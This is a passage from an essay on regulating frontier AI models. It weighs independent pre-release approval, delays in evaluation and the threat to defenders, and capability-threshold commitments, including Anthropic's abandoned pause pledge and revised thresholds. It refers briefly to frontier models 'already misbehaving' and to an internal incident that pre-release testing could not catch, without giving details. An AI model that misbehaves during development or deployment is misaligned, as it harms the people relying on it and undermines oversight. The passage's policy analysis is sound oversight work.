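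Requiring approval before release would let an outside body block a new model. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues for an independent regulator by comparing AI with nuclear power, for which the United States created an agency with inspection powers instead of waiting for a meltdown. That agency also licenses reactors before they operate. State lawmakers have tried milder measures for AI. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and New York's original RAISE Act would both have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. New York removed that ban when it amended the RAISE Act.

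Approval would be slow at the pace of recent reviews. One team that needed 67 days per model would finish five or six reviews a year, while about seven models a year set ECI records. More teams could work in parallel, but every model would still wait about two months, during which the frontier normally gains 2 to 3 ECI points. That is a small loss for a customer with ordinary office work, but security teams could lose more. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months in hacking ability, a two-month wait would use up half the time defenders have to prepare.

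A regulator could avoid much of that loss by letting trusted defenders use a model during its review, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Early use by a small group would also provide some of the real-world evidence that METR relied on in March.

Another objection is that a check just before release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company long before customers get it. An approval rule would have to cover internal use to prevent such harm, and a regulator would then need people inside the company anyway.

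### Commitments tied to measured capabilities

A developer can also promise in advance to act when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Such a rule does not affect harmless models, however new they are, and applies to dangerous ones as soon as tests detect them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way, committing the company to pause if a model's capabilities required safeguards the company did not yet have.

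In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, which helped sponsor SB 53, lists it among the decisions that make him doubt what Anthropic stands for. The new policy introduced the regular Risk Reports that METR reviews, so outsiders now have more to examine. But a promise to pause is most valuable when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, which is also when a flexible policy is easiest to change.

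SB 53 would not prevent such a change, because a large developer has to follow its published framework but can rewrite it if it publishes its reasons. Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules on internal use.

It is also hard to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated. The decision then depends on softer evidence, such as staff surveys, and METR has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from those. Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between February and August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). It may have had good reasons, but when a threshold changes, outsiders can't easily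 tell whether a model stayed below it.

A commitment can still work without a good upper bound on a model's abilities if the developer must assume that the model has crossed the threshold until it can show otherwise. OpenAI took roughly this approach in August, when it warned that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. Under this approach, some harmless models will face strict safeguards. Developers would also have a reason to pay for better tests, because a test that could clear a model would save them money.
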